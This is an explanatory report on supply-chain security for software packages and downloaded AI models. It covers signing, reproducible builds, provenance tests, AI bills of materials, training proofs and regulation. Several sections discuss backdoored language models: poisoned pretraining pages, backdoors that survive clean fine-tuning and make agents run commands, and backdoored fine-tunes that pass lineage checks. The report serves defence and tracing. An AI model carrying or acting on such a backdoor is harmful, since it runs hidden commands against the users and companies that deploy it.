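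Stricter identity checks might catch more hijacked releases, but they raise many alarms. The malicious Red Hat releases came from short-lived branches, which are separate working copies of the code. A signing certificate normally names the branch, so a check that compared every detail with earlier releases would probably have flagged the change. But the same check flags 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed this way, mostly because honest projects also release from different branches and tags. Ignoring branches and tags cuts the share to 13.9%, but it would also hide the difference in the Red Hat case.

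Other signs may be easier to act on, such as a failed job that has published a package. Both TanStack jobs that published malware failed because one of the project's own tests found a problem, but the packages were already public. SLSA suggests an alert for such cases, which would have exposed the attack within minutes.

Staged publishing, npm's approval step for new versions, could have stopped the packages before anyone installed them. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a project can now require this step for its automated releases. Since September, according to GitHub, maintainers cannot approve a release until npm's malware scan finishes. If TanStack had required staged publishing, the attackers would also have needed a maintainer to approve 84 releases that nobody on the project had planned.

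### Rebuilding a package to check it

An independent party can also rebuild the package from its public source code and compare the result with the published file. SLSA notes that a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious TanStack packages, because it would not have used the files the attackers planted.

Solarin and colleagues measured how often rebuilding an ordinary package from its source code reproduces the released version. Their program finds the source code behind a release, recreates the build environment, runs the standard build commands and compares the result with the release. It counts the two as a match if they are identical, if they have the same contents packed differently, or if they differ only in parts that don't run, such as documentation. Among 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI and two other registries, 53% to 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the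 registry.

Even in the best case, 13% of rebuilds did not match. Suppose one package in 1,000 contains tampering, a rebuild always exposes it, and 13% of untampered packages also fail to match. Of 100,000 packages, about 13,100 would fail, and only 100 of those would contain tampering, so a registry could not block packages just for failing to match. Many mismatches have minor causes, such as an unrecorded build tool version, so projects could reduce them by keeping better records.

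Many packages can't be rebuilt because between 15% and 42% of packages in the four registries have no valid link to a source repository, and even with a link it is often unclear which version of the code went into a release. A successful rebuild shows only that the package matches its source, so if the publisher put malware in the public source code, the rebuilt package will contain it too.

### Why training is hard to repeat

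The closest thing model weights have to source code is the training data, the training program and its settings, and publishers often keep some of these private. Even when everything is available, repeating the training can cost as much as doing it the first time. Meta reportedly used two clusters of 24,000 graphics processors each to train Llama 3.

Training also gives slightly different results each time, unless developers take great care to prevent it. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors split sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time, and different processors may round differently. These small differences can grow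 over thousands of training steps. The random starting values and the order of the training examples also affect the result.

A checker therefore has to accept some difference between the original and the repeat, which leaves room for tampering. Tanveer trained the small model GPT-2 twice with the same settings but different random seeds. The two versions' predictions differed about 3,800 times as much as another model's predictions changed when someone planted a backdoor in it. The comparison is rough because it involves two different models and only eight prompts, but it suggests that a check loose enough to accept an honest repeat could easily accept a backdoored model.

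Repeating the training is more realistic for a small adapter, which may take only hours to train on one processor. If the publisher shares the data, training code and random seed, and states the type of hardware used, a checker may be able to reproduce the weights very closely.

### Testing whether one model comes from another

Many publishers say which base model they started from, but registries usually don't verify this. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs compare each fine-tune's weights with those of its declared base and show each model's provenance before anyone downloads it. A statistical test can check the declared base even when the model is available only through an online service.

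Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and compare the first token each one produces. Their measure of similarity is

μ = prompts with the same next token / all prompts

Unrelated models agree quite often, so the test also compares the suspect with several control models. Suppose the suspect agrees with its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar control model on 410. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so a tester would conclude that the suspect comes from the parent.

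On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. It needs only one token per prompt and a modest number of prompts. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues did not try the test against publishers who disguise a model's origin. Heavy further training could also hide the relationship between models.

The test is most useful after someone finds a problem in a base model. A company could then use it to search for fine-tunes whose publishers never named that base, although the test would miss one or two in ten. It can't show what else the fine-tuning added, so a backdoored fine-tune that otherwise behaves like its parent should pass easily.

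### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it can list the base model, datasets, licence and training settings in a format that programs can read. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can search its bills of materials for every model trained on it.

In practice, AI bills of materials have large gaps. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated them automatically for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Twenty of the 100 points are for basic fields that every bill of materials contained.

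The fields that matter most for backdoors were often empty. The records listed a dataset for only 39% of the models and training settings for about 25%, so a search for a poisoned dataset would miss many of the models trained on it. The score measures only whether a field is filled in. The program copies what the publisher wrote, so a publisher who leaves out a poisoned dataset can still get a high score.

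### Proofs and hardware records of training

Erfan and colleagues list several systems that record training as it happens, so that users don't have to rely on the publisher's later description. AIBoMGen creates a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the model and details of the datasets and computing environment. Atlas, Laminator and AICert add evidence from hardware. Atlas, for instance, uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran.

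A hardware record can link particular data and settings to the resulting weights without anyone repeating the training. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the protected area, and check that the record covers the whole process. If someone trained a backdoor into the base model, even a perfect record of the fine-tuning will not reveal it.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The trainer produces a mathematical proof that each training step followed the rules. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is extremely slow. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one step for a model with 7 billion parameters would take about a week, and fine-tuning often takes hundreds of steps. Newer systems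 may be faster, but they would need to be several orders of magnitude faster to cover the language models people download.

### An honest record of poisoned training

Suppose an attacker plants poisoned pages in the web text that a developer uses to train a model, and nobody else knows. The developer records every file and setting truthfully and signs the result. The model has a backdoor even though every signature is valid, every hash matches, and a perfect proof of training would confirm that the developer followed the stated procedure.

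Later training may not remove a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which backdoors from poisoned pretraining data survived later training on clean data and could make agents run commands. If a company fine-tuned such a model on its own carefully checked data, the model would still be backdoored even though its build record was accurate.

Once someone identifies the poisoned pages, the developer can use the record to find out which models used them, provided it contains hashes of the data files. Users can then find out which fine-tunes came from those models. The dataset's name alone may not be enough, because many datasets change over time.

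### A signed fine-tune with a declared base

In an example that combines these measures, a company downloads a fine-tuned model that sorts customers' emails. Right after training, the publisher signed the whole model folder and a record of the hashes of the base model, the dataset and the training program. The company knows the publisher's signing identity and checks the signature just before loading the model.

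| What goes wrong | Effect of the signed record |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights on the registry | Ruled out, because the hashes no longer match |
| Someone changes the chat template after signing | Ruled out, because the signature covers the whole folder |
| A stranger registers the publisher's deleted account name | Ruled out, unless the stranger also controls the signing identity |
| The base model turns out to have a backdoor | Traceable, because the record identifies the base |
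| The dataset turns out to be poisoned | Traceable, because the record identifies the dataset |
| The publisher plants a backdoor on purpose | Left open, though the signature links the model to the publisher |
| An insider changes the weights before signing | Left open |
| The publisher lies about the base or the data | Left open, though a lineage test may expose a false base |
| A thief signs a model with the publisher's account | Left open, though the public log may reveal it |

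The check prevents the attacks in the first three rows only if the company refuses to run a model that fails it. The traceable problems can do harm until someone discovers them, after which the record helps the company find the affected models quickly. For a deliberate backdoor, the main benefit is deterrence, because a publisher with a reputation to lose has a reason not to sign one. However, an attacker can sign with a new account and abandon it afterwards.

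If the company compresses the model before using it, the publisher's signature no longer matches. The company can sign the compressed version and name the original in the new record. CoSAI calls this signature chaining.

### What law and official guidance ask of suppliers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software that companies sell in the EU. Manufacturers must keep a machine-readable bill of materials that lists at least the main components of each product, but they don't have to publish it. They must also take due care when they include components from others. Under the Act's original timetable, most duties apply from 11 December 2027.

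The Act largely exempts open-source software that people share outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a free fine-tune to Hugging Face would probably have no duties under it, but a company that sells a product containing the fine-tune would have some.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary can show what kinds of sources a developer used, but it need not identify individual files, so it may be too general to trace a poisoned one. Guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, and few fine-tunes come close to that.

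In joint guidelines from 2023, the British and American cyber agencies and their partners in other countries recommend that developers share hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends. Solarin and colleagues note that government agencies also recommend builds that others can reproduce for ordinary software. Neither recommendation is binding. A company can require both in its contracts with suppliers, but it has no such contract with the anonymous publisher of a free model.
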